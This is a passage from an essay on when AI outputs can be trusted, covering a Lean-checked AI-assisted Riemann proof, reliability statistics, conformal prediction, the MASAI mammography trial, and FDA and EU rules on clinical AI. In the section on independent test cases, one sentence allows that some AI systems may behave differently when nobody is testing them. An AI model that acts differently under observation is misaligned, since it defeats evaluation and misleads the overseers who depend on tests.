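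Friedman's objection is more convincing as an argument that scepticism is a way of learning. In an example he borrows from the mathematician David Bessis, someone who doubts that a straight line crosses a circle at no more than two points tries to picture one crossing at three. By failing, they begin to see why it is impossible. A certificate can't give anyone that experience, but people can be justified in accepting the theorem without it.

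Richard DeMillo and Richard Lipton go further than Friedman. In 1979, they and Alan Perlis argued that mathematicians come to believe a theorem through a social process in which people read the proof, criticise it and use it in their own work. In *The Industrialization of Noise*, DeMillo and Lipton (2026) apply this argument to OpenAI's 722 papers, which they call industrial pollution. They argue that posting a result isn't the same as submitting it to the community, whose attention is limited.

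The Riemann case does not fit easily with their account of belief, because the Lean and Mathlib communities declared full confidence within a day, long before anyone had absorbed the argument. There was a social process, but it mostly concerned the statement and the checkers. Another proof that appeared the same day had gone through something closer to the traditional process. According to Torres, Ravi Vakil of Stanford posted a 940-page draft that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI and that another mathematician had been reading for months. About eight hours later, Vakil added that several people had used AI models to identify problems in it.

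Mathematicians can already use the result without understanding Alpöge's proof. Thousands of published theorems assume the Riemann hypothesis, and those that need no other assumption are now proved without it. A mathematician can drop the assumption from her own theorem, but she has to check which version she assumed. Maier notes that the generalised result covers only Dirichlet L-functions, not the wider families that people often call by the same name.

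### Explaining the proof

DeMillo and Lipton are more convincing when they say that mathematics needs people to understand its proofs. A number theorist who knows only that the hypothesis is true can use it as a premise, but she can't adapt the method to another problem. On the day of the release, Tao's *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) ranked three new AI-assisted results by how well "digested" they were, with a human-readable proof about fluid flow first and the Riemann proof last.

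Volunteers quickly mapped the proof's structure. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) describes one very hard estimate followed by two steps that mathematicians understand well. The estimate puts an upper limit on certain weighted sums over the prime numbers. If the zeta function had a non-trivial zero to the right of Riemann's line, these sums would exceed the limit somewhere, so there can't be one. The function's symmetry pairs each non-trivial zero on the left of the line with one on the right, which rules out zeros on the left too.

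Nearly all the difficulty lies in the estimate. Its proof adapts Stepanov's method, which mathematicians had used to prove a related result in a setting where polynomials can have a zero repeated many times at the same point. Whole numbers have no obvious equivalent of these repeated zeros. Alpöge credits Claude with the idea of imitating them through a long chain of operations called theta lifts, whose number grows like the square root of the length of the prime sum.

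Rubinstein has begun a guide in the style of classical number theory, with help from Claude and two other AI systems. The 265-page draft of 22 November derives the Riemann hypothesis from one main inequality, which it reduces to thirteen hypotheses. It proves none of these outright, so a reader can follow much of the argument but still has to rely on Lean for the hardest parts.

On 25 November, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, together with Claude, posted a version of the proof with about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the original length. The next day, Rubinstein's team found that it proved exactly the same five statements and that all six kernels they ran had accepted it. Sernau's group also posted a "readable" edition of about 300,000 lines, which is presumably longer because it includes material that helps people follow the argument but that a computer doesn't need.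 Even someone who had followed every line might not see why theta lifts were the right tool, or where else they might work. Torres quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who expects that extracting the ideas will take years.

All of this work is about understanding the proof, which doesn't require understanding Claude. Number theorists may one day have a 200-page version that they can teach to graduate students. They would then know why the Riemann hypothesis is true, but not which computations inside Claude led it to suggest theta lifts. Even if researchers managed to trace those computations, they would still need the mathematics to find out whether the suggestion was any good.

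A mathematician who had mastered the proof would therefore not have reached the epistemic level of trust, even though she would have the best possible reasons for accepting the theorem.

The certificate also covers only the five theorems in Alpöge's files. If Claude told him that the same method settled another conjecture, the Riemann proof would be a good reason to take the claim seriously, but he would need a new proof before relying on it.

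## How much testing does a certificate need when single outputs cannot be checked?

Lean's kernel can establish that a particular theorem is true, but no comparable check exists for a predicted five-year cancer risk of 2.9%. Anyone who certifies the breast cancer program has to judge it by its results on a sample of cases. The strength of that evidence depends on the sample's size and on how closely future patients resemble the people in it.

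### The rule of three

Suppose a program looks for collapsed lungs on chest X-rays. Testers run it on 3,000 X-rays from patients with confirmed collapsed lungs, and it flags all of them. Its true miss rate might be zero, but a program that missed one case in 10,000 would probably have passed the same test. The testers need to know how high the miss rate could plausibly be.

If the program misses a fraction p of cases, it flags any one of them with probability 1 − p. If the cases are independent, it flags all n of them with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. By convention, statisticians rule out any value of p that would have made a clean result less than 5% likely. The highest value they can't rule out is the one for which

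(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so

p ≈ 3/n

By the rule of three, 3,000 trials without a miss put the upper limit on the miss rate at about 1 in 1,000. A program that missed one case in 1,000 would complete the test without a miss only about 5% of the time.

In *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations without a death. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can rule out only death rates above roughly 5%.

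The rule of three applies only when testing finds no failures. A single failure raises the 3 to about 4.7, so testers would then need about 4,700 cases in total to support a failure rate below 1 in 1,000.

The cases must also be independent. Thirty X-rays from each of 100 patients don't count as 3,000 cases, because a program that reads one image of a patient correctly will probably read the others correctly. The program must behave the same way when nobody is testing it, which is a safe assumption for a program that reads X-rays but not for every AI system.

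A test with no misses overall can still leave a lot of doubt about a small group. If only 30 of the 3,000 X-rays came from children, the test rules out a miss rate above 1 in 1,000 for patients like those in the whole sample, but only a rate above about 1 in 10 for children.

### Failure rates too low to test

Each tenfold reduction in the failure rate takes ten times as many clean trials to support, which soon becomes impossible. Critical systems on civil aircraft are usually required to have fewer than one catastrophic failure per billion hours (10⁻⁹ per hour). Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, point out that this isn't excessive, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure in 30 years. But by the rule of three, engineers would have to run the system for three billion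 hours, or about 340,000 years, without a failure to support the claim.

Also in 1993, Butler and Finelli did a similar calculation at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight. A single copy would run for about 1.1 million years, on average, before its first failure. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take an average of 114 years.

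Engineers can have separate teams write three versions of a program and use whichever answer at least two versions give, but this avoids such long tests only if they can show that the versions fail independently. If they do, and each version fails once in a million runs, two or more will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, independence implies a joint failure about once in ten billion hours, but the true rate is once in ten million. Engineers could test that system for 100 years and would probably never see a joint failure. When John Knight and Nancy Leveson ran 27 versions of a real program on a million inputs, joint failures were much more common than independence would predict.

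Littlewood and Strigini also ask what someone should expect if they begin with no opinion about a program and then see it run for t₀ hours without failing. On their analysis, the chance that it will run for at least another t hours is

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the program has a 50% chance of failing within the next 1,000 and a 10% chance of lasting another 9,000. An engineer may have good reasons to be more optimistic, such as a simple design or a long history with similar products. But if she claims a failure rate far below what the test can support, most of her confidence must come from those reasons.

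The limit depends on how many decisions a system makes and how quickly testers can reproduce them. Flight software may handle ten inputs a second. According to Butler and Finelli, a system that received one input a month, and that engineers could test in a tenth of a second per input, would need only about 16 days of testing for the same level of reliability. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, said they had never meant to set one numerical limit for all software. Cheaper computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but engineers then have to worry about whether the simulation is realistic and whether it can detect wrong answers. A hospital could run a program on a million stored mammograms fairly quickly, but to detect wrong answers it would still have to find out which of the women had cancer.

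A mathematical proof can cover every input at once, as Claude's proofs about software libraries did, but it requires an exact specification, and nobody has one for what a tumour looks like on an X-ray.

Medicine rarely needs a failure rate of one in a billion. Littlewood and Strigini give the example of robotic surgery, where human surgeons fail often enough that even a moderately dependable robot might reduce the risk to patients. Radiologists also miss cancers, and investigators can realistically test whether a program misses more than they do, because the test needs thousands of patients rather than billions.

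### Turning uncertain answers into reliable lists

A program that often gets a diagnosis wrong can still be useful if doctors can tell which of its diagnoses are uncertain. Many programs attach a probability to each possible diagnosis, but a program can assign 99% to diagnoses that are right only 80% of the time. Conformal prediction corrects for this without changing the program. It replaces the single answer with a list of answers and guarantees how often the list will contain the right one, a frequency called coverage.

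Angelopoulos and Bates (2021), in *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification*, explain a simple version. For 90% coverage and 999 calibration cases, it works like this:

1. Collect 999 cases with known diagnoses that the developers did not use for training.
2. Give each case a score, which is 1 minus the probability that the program assigned to the true diagnosis. A high score means that the program did badly.
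3. Sort the scores and use the 900th smallest as the threshold.
4. For a new patient, list every diagnosis for which 1 minus the program's probability is no higher than the threshold.

Suppose the program classifies skin lesions and the threshold is 0.85. The list then includes every diagnosis with a probability of at least 15%. If the program gives a new lesion a 70% chance of being a harmless mole, a 20% chance of being a melanoma and a 10% chance of being a wart, the list contains mole and melanoma. For an easier image, with a 97% chance of a mole, the list contains only mole.

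Setting the threshold at the 900th score gives the list a 90% chance of including the new patient's true diagnosis. If the doctor already knew that diagnosis, she could calculate its score too, bringing the total to 1,000. If the new patient comes from the same population as the others, the new score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000 (ignoring ties). The list includes the true diagnosis if this score is no higher than the threshold, which happens when its rank is 900 or below. The probability of that is 900/1,000. With n calibration cases, the threshold is the score at position 0.9 × (n + 1), rounded up.

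The argument doesn't depend on how the model works or how good it is. If the model assigned probabilities at random, the procedure would still reach 90% coverage by producing lists too long to be useful. The guarantee therefore has to be read together with the length of the lists.

The 90% is also an average over different possible sets of calibration cases, but a hospital has only one set. With 999 cases, its long-run coverage will usually be between 88% and 92%.

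More importantly, the 90% coverage is an average over patients. Suppose 1,000 people use the skin program, of whom 900 have harmless moles and 100 have melanomas. If the lists include the right answer for 95% of the moles and 45% of the melanomas, they include it for 855 + 45 = 900 people. That is the promised 90%, but the program leaves melanoma off the list for 55 of the 100 people who have it.

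Researchers have found less extreme versions of this in real patient data. *Stochastic Grouping Conformal Prediction for Effective Subgroup Reliability* (2026) reports that standard conformal prediction met its overall coverage target on a large set of hospital records but had lower coverage for several clinically important groups. *When Is a Conformal Guarantee Fair* (2026) found that ranges forecasting Alzheimer's disease were right more often than intended for the majority, whose disease was easy to predict, and less often than intended for high-risk patients. The two errors cancelled out in the average.

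A developer can calculate a separate threshold for each group if every group has enough calibration cases. For 90% coverage, the procedure needs at least nine cases per group to set a threshold, and a threshold based on nine cases is very imprecise. The Alzheimer's researchers developed a correction that restored coverage for most of the high-risk groups but failed for the rarest ones, which had fewer than 20 calibration patients.

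No refinement can extend the guarantee to each individual. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that if a method makes no assumptions about the data, it can promise 90% coverage for every kind of patient only by listing all the possible answers. So statistics doesn't remove the grouping problem that reliabilists face.

### The MASAI trial

Coverage also measures only how often a program is right. London wanted trials of outcomes as well, and Swedish researchers have completed one for mammography. Between April 2021 and December 2022, the Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence trial (MASAI) randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. The program, Transpara, looks for existing cancers rather than estimating future risk as Clairity Breast does.

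In the control group, two radiologists read every mammogram, which is standard practice in Europe. In the other group, Transpara first gave each mammogram a score from 1 to 10, as *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*, by Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, describes. One radiologist read those with scores of 1 to 9, and two read those with a score of 10. The radiologists could see the score, and for scores of 8 or more the program also marked suspicious areas. They were supposed to call back women whose scores were in the highest 1% unless the alarm was obviously false, but they always made the decision. When the program failed to produce a score, as it did for 0.8% of women in an early analysis, radiologists read the mammogram in the usual way.

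The investigators planned an analysis after 80,000 women in case using fewer readers was dangerous. They could have stopped the trial if screening with AI was finding only 3 cancers per 1,000 women. It was finding 6.1, compared with 5.1 in the control group, so they continued.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025) reported the workload and the cancers that screening found. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, January 2026) added the main result, the number of interval cancers. These are cancers that screening didn't find and doctors diagnosed before the next round or within two years.

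| | Screening with AI | Standard screening |
|---|---|---|
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Readings by radiologists | 61,248 | 109,692 |
| Cancers found at screening, per 1,000 women | 6.4 | 5.0 |
| Interval cancers, per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Sensitivity (share of cancers that screening found) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Specificity (share of women without cancer whom screening cleared) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

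The rate of interval cancers was 12% lower with AI (1.55 versus 1.76), but this difference could easily be due to chance. The rates correspond to only about 82 interval cancers in the AI group and 93 in the other. If the two kinds of screening were equally good, chance would produce a difference at least this large about 41% of the time. Science Media Centre Spain's *A clinical trial involving more than 100,000 women shows that AI improves* (2026) nonetheless reported that AI reduced interval cancers by 12% and quoted a radiologist who called the reduction clinically relevant.

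MASAI was a non-inferiority trial, designed to test whether the new method was acceptably close to the old one. The investigators decided in advance to accept AI if they could rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20%. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's was 0.65 to 1.18, so the data are compatible with anything from 35% fewer interval cancers to 18% more. AI passed narrowly, since 1.18 is just below the limit of 1.20. The interval also includes 1, so the trial did not show that AI reduces interval cancers. It may well do so, but a larger trial would be needed to show it.

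The choice of 20% is partly a value judgement. A 20% increase over the control group's rate would have meant about 35 extra interval cancers per 100,000 women. The investigators thought this risk reasonable because AI could save work, and it did reduce the number of readings by 44%. A hospital short of radiologists may agree. A woman choosing where to be screened benefits less directly from the saving and might prefer a stricter limit.

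The improvement in sensitivity, by contrast, is unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.031), but it comes mostly from the extra cancers found at screening, 338 with AI compared with 262 without. There were only about 11 fewer interval cancers. Finding a cancer early helps if it would otherwise have become dangerous, but some tumours never would have, and women who have them are treated unnecessarily. Lång and colleagues were concerned about this because the early analysis showed a large increase in in situ cancers, which haven't spread into the surrounding tissue. The later figures were more reassuring. Hernström and colleagues found 68 in situ cancers with AI and 45 without, but about half of the increase was in high-grade cancers and none was in the lowest grade. AI also found more invasive cancers, 270 compared with 217. We don't yet know whether fewer women will die as a result.

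The MASAI trial is strong evidence for using one version of one program, Transpara 1.7.0, in one particular way. All the mammograms came from one type of machine, and 16 radiologists at a single centre, most with more than five years of experience, read them. The investigators didn't record race or ethnicity, so we can't tell whether the results were equally good for different racial or ethnic groups. The trial also didn't test the program without a radiologist. In the early analysis, 36 of the 244 cancers in the AI group had scores below 10, and each was found with only one radiologist reading the images. A hospital that let the program clear women with scores below 10 by itself couldn't cite MASAI as evidence that this was safe.

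Within those limits, the trial supports reliance on Transpara at the pragmatic level of trust.

### When the patients change

A program that does well in tests at one hospital can do poorly at another because of distribution shift, a difference between the test cases and the cases people use the program on.

*Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) gives an example with models that predict chronic kidney disease. The researchers used conformal prediction with a target coverage of 90%. Coverage was as high as 97% on patients from the original data set, but fell to between 22% and 25% on patients from MIMIC, a large collection of American hospital records. Two of the models gave a single diagnosis for almost every MIMIC patient, and about three quarters of those diagnoses were wrong, although the single answers might have looked decisive.

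These were research models, and a commercial product might not fail so badly. The mathematics of conformal prediction was still correct, but the argument about ranks assumes that a new patient is equally likely to have any rank among the calibration cases. If the new patients are generally harder to diagnose, their scores will tend to rank near the top, and more than 10% will exceed the threshold.

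Shift can happen even if every patient is as easy to diagnose as before. In the skin example, the lists included the right answer for 95% of moles and 45% of melanomas. If a specialist clinic where half of the lesions are melanomas starts using the same program, coverage falls from 90% to 70% just because the mix of patients is different. *Pitfalls of Conformal Predictions for Medical Image Classification* (2025) demonstrated both kinds of shift on images from CAMELYON17, a collection of tissue slides. Coverage met the target on images like those used for calibration, but missed it on images from a different source and when the researchers changed only the proportions of the diagnoses.

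If a clinic knows its usual mix of diagnoses from past records, it can reweight the calibration cases to match. It can also collect new calibration cases from its own patients, which corrects for different machines too. Neither remedy requires inspecting the model's internals, but both require the clinic to realise that its patients differ from the calibration cases and to have enough confirmed diagnoses.

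### Monitoring after release

Shift can also begin after a successful trial, for example when a hospital replaces its X-ray machines. Lång and colleagues write that anyone who introduces AI into screening needs a system for monitoring its performance. The most important outcome, the number of interval cancers, takes two years to count.

Interval cancer is also rare. At the rate in MASAI's control group, a clinic that screens 10,000 women a year should expect about 18 cases. Chance alone could easily make this 10 or 26. If the program deteriorated and caused 20% more, the clinic would expect about 21, which its staff could not distinguish from chance. A screening programme that pooled results from 100,000 women would expect about 176, with chance variation of roughly 27 either way. A 20% increase would add 35 and would probably be noticeable. Monitoring therefore works much better for a region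 or a country than for a single hospital.

Meanwhile, hospitals can watch for quicker signs. During MASAI, the investigators tracked the share of women whom radiologists called back, because a fall could have meant they were missing cancers. A hospital could also track the share of mammograms that get the highest score. If that share jumped from 10% to 15% the week a new machine arrived, someone should investigate.

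Such signs show that something has changed, but the change may be harmless. *Diagnosing Conformal Prediction Failures Under Distribution Shift* (2026) examined a set of prediction tasks before and during the COVID-19 pandemic. Coverage, which had a target of 90%, ranged from 83.6% to 99.9% before the shift and from 12% to 100% afterwards. Two standard statistical tests detected a shift in every task, so they couldn't distinguish the tasks where coverage had collapsed from those where it hadn't. A method that keeps adjusting the threshold restored coverage on average, but it made the lists much less informative.

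Falling coverage is a more direct warning than a change in the inputs. The kidney researchers suggest using it as an alarm, since a drop from 97% to 22% would immediately show a hospital that the model no longer suited its patients. For many diseases the warning would probably come later, because the hospital can calculate coverage only once it knows the true diagnoses.

### Software updates

By the time MASAI's main result appeared, the maker of Transpara had released version 2.1, with a different design and more training data. In *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, Larsen, Lee and colleagues (2026) compared version 2.1 with version 1.7 on 117,709 screening examinations from Norway.

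The new version looked better overall. Of the 737 cancers that radiologists had found at these screenings, version 1.7 gave the highest score to 87.1% and version 2.1 to 93.5%. But among the 200 interval cancers, the figures were 45.0% and 44.5%. Two radiologists had read every image without AI, so the update mainly helped with cancers that people were already finding. It brought no overall improvement on the cancers they had missed, which a screening programme would most like to catch.

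The update also moved individual scores in both directions. It raised 58 of the 737 screen-detected cancers to a score of 10 but lowered 11 from 10. Under MASAI's rules, those 11 mammograms would have had one reader instead of two. Among the interval cancers, the update raised 23 to the highest score and lowered 24.

None of this shows that version 2.1 would do worse in a trial. One reader might have caught all 11 cancers whose scores fell, and radiologists who saw a 10 beside a faint shadow might have looked at it more carefully. Re-running old images can't settle this, because the radiologists who read them never saw the scores.

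Testing a new version on stored mammograms is still much cheaper than running a new trial. Lång and colleagues planned to store MASAI's mammograms so that researchers could run later versions on them and compare the scores with what happened to each woman. If a new version gives nearly the same scores, the old trial is good evidence about it. If many scores change, a hospital could keep two readers for every mammogram at first, and move to one only after its own results show that the second reader is rarely needed.

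## What do regulation and professional review add?

Few hospitals could run a trial like MASAI for every program they buy, so they rely on regulators to decide how much evidence a maker must produce. Regulators often rely on clinicians to notice when a program is wrong. American law exempts some medical software from device regulation if a clinician can independently review the basis of its advice.

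### Advice that a clinician can review

Congress created this exemption in December 2016. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets it, although the guidance isn't legally binding. A program is exempt only if it meets four conditions:

1. It doesn't analyse medical images, signals from diagnostic tests or continuous readings from sensors.
2. It works with medical information such as symptoms, single test results and clinical guidelines.
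3. It supports the decisions of a health professional, not a patient.
4. It enables the professional to review the basis of a recommendation independently, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

Clairity Breast fails the first condition because it analyzes mammograms. But Innolitics' *2026 FDA Guidance* (2026), a transcript of the same document, lists a program for similar patients as an example of exempt software. The program takes a woman's family history, earlier mammogram results and BRCA1 status (whether she carries a gene variant that raises her risk) from her record. It suggests that her clinician consider more frequent mammograms or an extra ultrasound. If the patient's mother and sister both had breast cancer, the clinician could compare this suggestion with a published guideline and could also notice if the record had left out the sister.

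To explain the "basis" of a recommendation, FDA recommends a plain-language account of the intended patients, the inputs, the general method, the data behind it and the results of studies that tested it. This account can omit the model's internals. The program should also point out missing or unexpected data about the patient. Most of this is evidence for the pragmatic level of trust. But FDA adds that it helps to see how the software applied its logic to a particular patient, for instance by matching the patient's record to a guideline's criteria. A neural network that read only health records could meet the other recommendations, but this one would be difficult to meet.

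FDA doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions from regulation, because the professional probably wouldn't have time to review the advice. A program that predicts a patient's long-term risk of heart trouble from her weight, smoking and blood pressure may be exempt, but one that predicts her risk over the next 24 hours will not be. Many cases fall in between, and the law firm Covington points out in *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) that FDA hasn't explained when a decision counts as time-critical.

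The 2026 guidance also relaxed one restriction. According to another law firm, Hooper Lundy, exempt software previously had to offer a list of treatments. FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against a program that gives a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the program meets the other conditions. A doctor can agree with a single recommendation without comparing options, as she would have to with a list, so the change makes it more important that she actually reviews the recommendation.

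Software that doesn't qualify for the exemption counts as a medical device, and its maker usually has to give FDA evidence about its performance. As with the breast program, clinicians don't have to understand how it reaches its results. The evidence varies a great deal, though. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (Babic, Gerke and colleagues, 2021) reports that FDA had cleared most AI devices through the 510(k) route. There, a maker has to show only that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, usually without a clinical trial.

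### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on the makers and users of "high-risk" systems even when a professional reviews every output. These systems include AI in products that already need an outside assessment, such as many medical devices, and AI for listed sensitive uses, such as hiring and credit scoring.

The European Commission's *Article 13* requires makers to supply instructions for use that state how accurate the system was in testing, what could reduce that accuracy and, "when appropriate", how well it works for particular groups of people. The instructions must also describe the system's ability to help explain its outputs, but only "where applicable". The maker of an opaque system can therefore apparently comply by reporting good tests honestly.

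The European Commission's *Article 14* requires the makers of an AI system to enable the people who supervise it in use to understand its capacities and limits, interpret its outputs, override it and stop it. Makers must also help supervisors stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output. When a system identifies people remotely from their faces or other physical features, two competent people must usually confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

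In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for countering this bias between the makers of AI systems and the organisations that use them. Awareness of the bias may achieve little by itself, since a radiologist can know about it and still accept a wrong suggestion. Article 14 doesn't set a minimum share of errors that supervisors must catch.

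Before selling a high-risk system, the maker has to show that it meets the requirements, which is called conformity assessment. Under the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Article 43*, makers assess their own systems, without an outside body, for nearly all the listed uses, including hiring and credit scoring. Biometric systems need an outside assessor unless the maker has fully applied official standards. AI in medical devices goes through the existing device assessment, with the Act's requirements added. A company that buys hiring software will therefore often rely on the seller's own assessment, the kind of situation that worried Guerrero.

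Most of these duties don't apply yet. An amending law, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), postponed them when it took effect on 27 July 2026. The requirements for instructions and oversight will apply to the listed uses from 2 December 2027, and to AI in products such as medical devices from 2 August 2028. Systems already on the market by then will be exempt unless their makers significantly change the design, although systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030. In the meantime, the EU's existing device laws still cover medical AI.

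The Act also gives people a right to an explanation of some decisions. According to the European Commission's *Article 86*, a person seriously affected by a decision can ask the organisation that made it to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. A bank could tell a rejected applicant that a credit score had counted heavily against him, and that his missed payments and low income were the main reasons. It wouldn't have to describe the model's internal computations. The consumer organisation BEUC argues in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that such explanations must enable people to challenge decisions effectively. If the missed payments were someone else's, the applicant could show this, so the bank's explanation may be more useful to him than an account of the network.

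This right covers only the listed uses, so a woman with a mammogram score couldn't invoke it merely because the score came from a high-risk medical device. The Future of Life Institute's *Article 86* lists the right as applying from 2 August 2026. But the rules that classify a system as high-risk don't apply until December 2027, so it is unclear how useful the right will be before then.

### Who answers for harm?

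Regulators can fine a company, but an injured patient usually has to sue to get compensation. The law varies between countries, but broadly, a clinician is liable for falling short of what a competent colleague would have done. A hospital can be liable for its staff and for its own carelessness, such as ignoring a warning about its software. The software's maker can be liable for a defective product or misleading instructions.

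Suppose the clinician accepts the 1% score for the woman with the family history and doesn't offer her an extra scan, and a tumour appears a year later. A court might ask whether a competent clinician would have relied on the score despite the history. If the maker knew the program underestimated risk in such families and didn't disclose this, much of the blame should shift to the maker.

The patient will find it harder to prove her case against the maker if the model is opaque, because she can't show what went wrong inside the network. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive tries to deal with this for products, including software, that reach the market after 9 December 2026. If technical complexity makes a defect excessively difficult to prove, a court can presume the defect existed, provided the patient shows that it is likely. She could do this with evidence from outside the model,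 such as a high rate of missed cancers among similar women.

The American exemption could shift blame towards clinicians. If software is sold on the basis that a doctor will review every recommendation, its maker can argue after a mistake that the doctor should have caught it. That argument is fair if the doctor had the time and information to catch the mistake, but not if hardly any doctor would have noticed it.

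### Asking a chatbot instead

A patient who pastes her mammogram report into a general-purpose chatbot loses many of these protections. The breast program comes with a stated use, a description of the women in its studies and a warning about scores above 5%. The chatbot probably has no tested error rate for questions like hers. No clinician reviews the answer before she reads it, and its answer may not account for her sister unless she mentions her.

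FDA regards software that gives medical recommendations to patients as a device. But whether a program counts as a device depends on what its maker intends it for, and a company can say that its chatbot isn't for medical use. Covington notes that FDA's 2026 guidance still concentrates on tools for professionals. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations* cover duties that have applied in the EU since 2 August 2026, such as telling people that they are dealing with an AI system. This disclosure doesn't show the patient how often the system's answers are right. She can still use the chatbot to prepare questions for her clinician, or ask it for sources and read them herself.

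### When does a reviewer reduce errors?

Many of these rules are based on the assumption that human review of an AI's outputs improves the final decisions. Whether it does depends on how many errors the reviewer corrects and how many correct answers she overturns.

Suppose an AI is wrong in 5% of cases. A reviewer corrects 40% of its errors but also overturns 2% of its correct answers. In 1,000 cases:

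- The AI makes 50 errors. The reviewer corrects 20 of them, leaving 30.
- The AI gets 950 cases right. The reviewer overturns 19 of them.

The final decisions contain 49 errors, so the error rate has fallen only from 5% to 4.9%. In general, if the AI's error rate is e, the reviewer corrects a share c of its errors and overturns a share w of its correct answers, the final error rate is

e × (1 − c) + (1 − e) × w

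The same reviewer would help a worse AI much more, reducing an error rate of 20% to 13.6%. But if the AI were wrong in only 1% of cases, she would correct 4 errors in every 1,000 cases and introduce about 20, raising the error rate to about 2.6%. Reviewers therefore have to become more cautious about overruling an AI as it improves, or they will make its results worse.

The two kinds of mistake may not be equally serious, however. If the 20 errors the reviewer corrects are missed cancers and the 19 she introduces are unnecessary scans, her review is well worth having.

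A hospital could also ask her to review fewer cases. Suppose the AI can pick out 100 uncertain cases that contain 30 of its 50 errors. If she reviews only those, she corrects 12 errors and introduces one or two, and the final error rate is about 3.9%. She does better with a tenth of the work because she has fewer chances to overturn a correct answer.

A hospital can test whether its reviewers help by mixing old cases with known answers into their work and including a deliberately wrong AI output with some of them. Staff should know about this, and nobody should use the test cases to treat a patient. Airports do something similar by adding images of weapons to the X-rays of passengers' bags.

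### Do professionals catch wrong outputs?

Dratsch and colleagues tested this in 2023 by giving 27 radiologists 50 mammograms to rate on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious a breast image is. Each came with a suggested rating that the radiologists believed was from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, which gave the readers a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, reports how often the radiologists chose the right rating:

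| Radiologists' experience | When the suggestion was right | When the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

If the radiologists had ignored the suggestions, they should have done about equally well in both columns, assuming the images were equally difficult. Even the very experienced radiologists corrected fewer than half of the errors. They also gave the wrong rating to almost 18% of the mammograms that came with a correct suggestion. At those rates, if the system were wrong 5% of the time, their ratings would be wrong almost 20% of the time.

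Real clinics probably do better than that. Neighbouring BI-RADS categories partly depend on judgement, so not every wrong rating would change a patient's care. The suggestions also came from the investigators rather than a working product, and 30% of those after the first ten were wrong. Rarer errors would do less harm in total, but a reader who almost never saw one might be even less likely to notice it.

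*Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, describes a similar pattern in a simulated study of 223 health professionals. Correct AI advice made them much more likely to decide correctly, but wrong advice made them less accurate than they were with no advice. According to the review, users also defer to an AI more when its output is harder to check, and those are often the cases where checking is most needed.

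*Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour et al., 2023) examined whether explanations protect clinicians from bad AI advice. In the study, 457 American clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused each patient's breathing problems. Everyone saw predictions from a standard model and from a deliberately biased one. About half also saw explanations that highlighted the parts of a chest X-ray that had supposedly influenced the model.

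The clinicians alone were right 73.0% of the time. The standard model raised their accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without explanations and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points without explanations and 9.1 points with them. Chance could account for this 2.2-point difference, so the study doesn't show that explanations helped clinicians resist the biased model. Even if the benefit was real, it offset only 2.2 points of the 11.3-point loss.

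*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Vaccaro et al., 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments in medicine and other fields. On average, people with AI did better than people alone, but worse than people or AI alone, whichever was better. The shortfall was fairly small, at 0.23 standard deviations. Combining the two tended to help where people were better than the AI and to hurt where the AI was better. The arithmetic above would lead us to expect this, since a reviewer of a good AI has fewer errors to correct and more right answers to change by mistake.

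These results are now historical, because current models are much stronger than the ones tested. AI probably outperforms reviewers at many more tasks than it did in 2024, so reviewers may make results worse more often. But they may also have learned when to trust it. MASAI suggests that review can work well in a carefully designed system, although it didn't test the AI alone.

### Clinicians who use language models

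Trials with language models have also produced mixed results. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* describes two early ones. In the first, which used written cases, doctors with access to GPT-4 reasoned about diagnoses no better than doctors with their usual resources, although the model did well by itself. A later trial of patient-care tasks found a modest improvement. The article adds that doctors may benefit more if they are trained in AI or if the software supports collaborative work. This suggests that doctors in the earlier trials needed a better way to use the model's advice more than they needed better advice.

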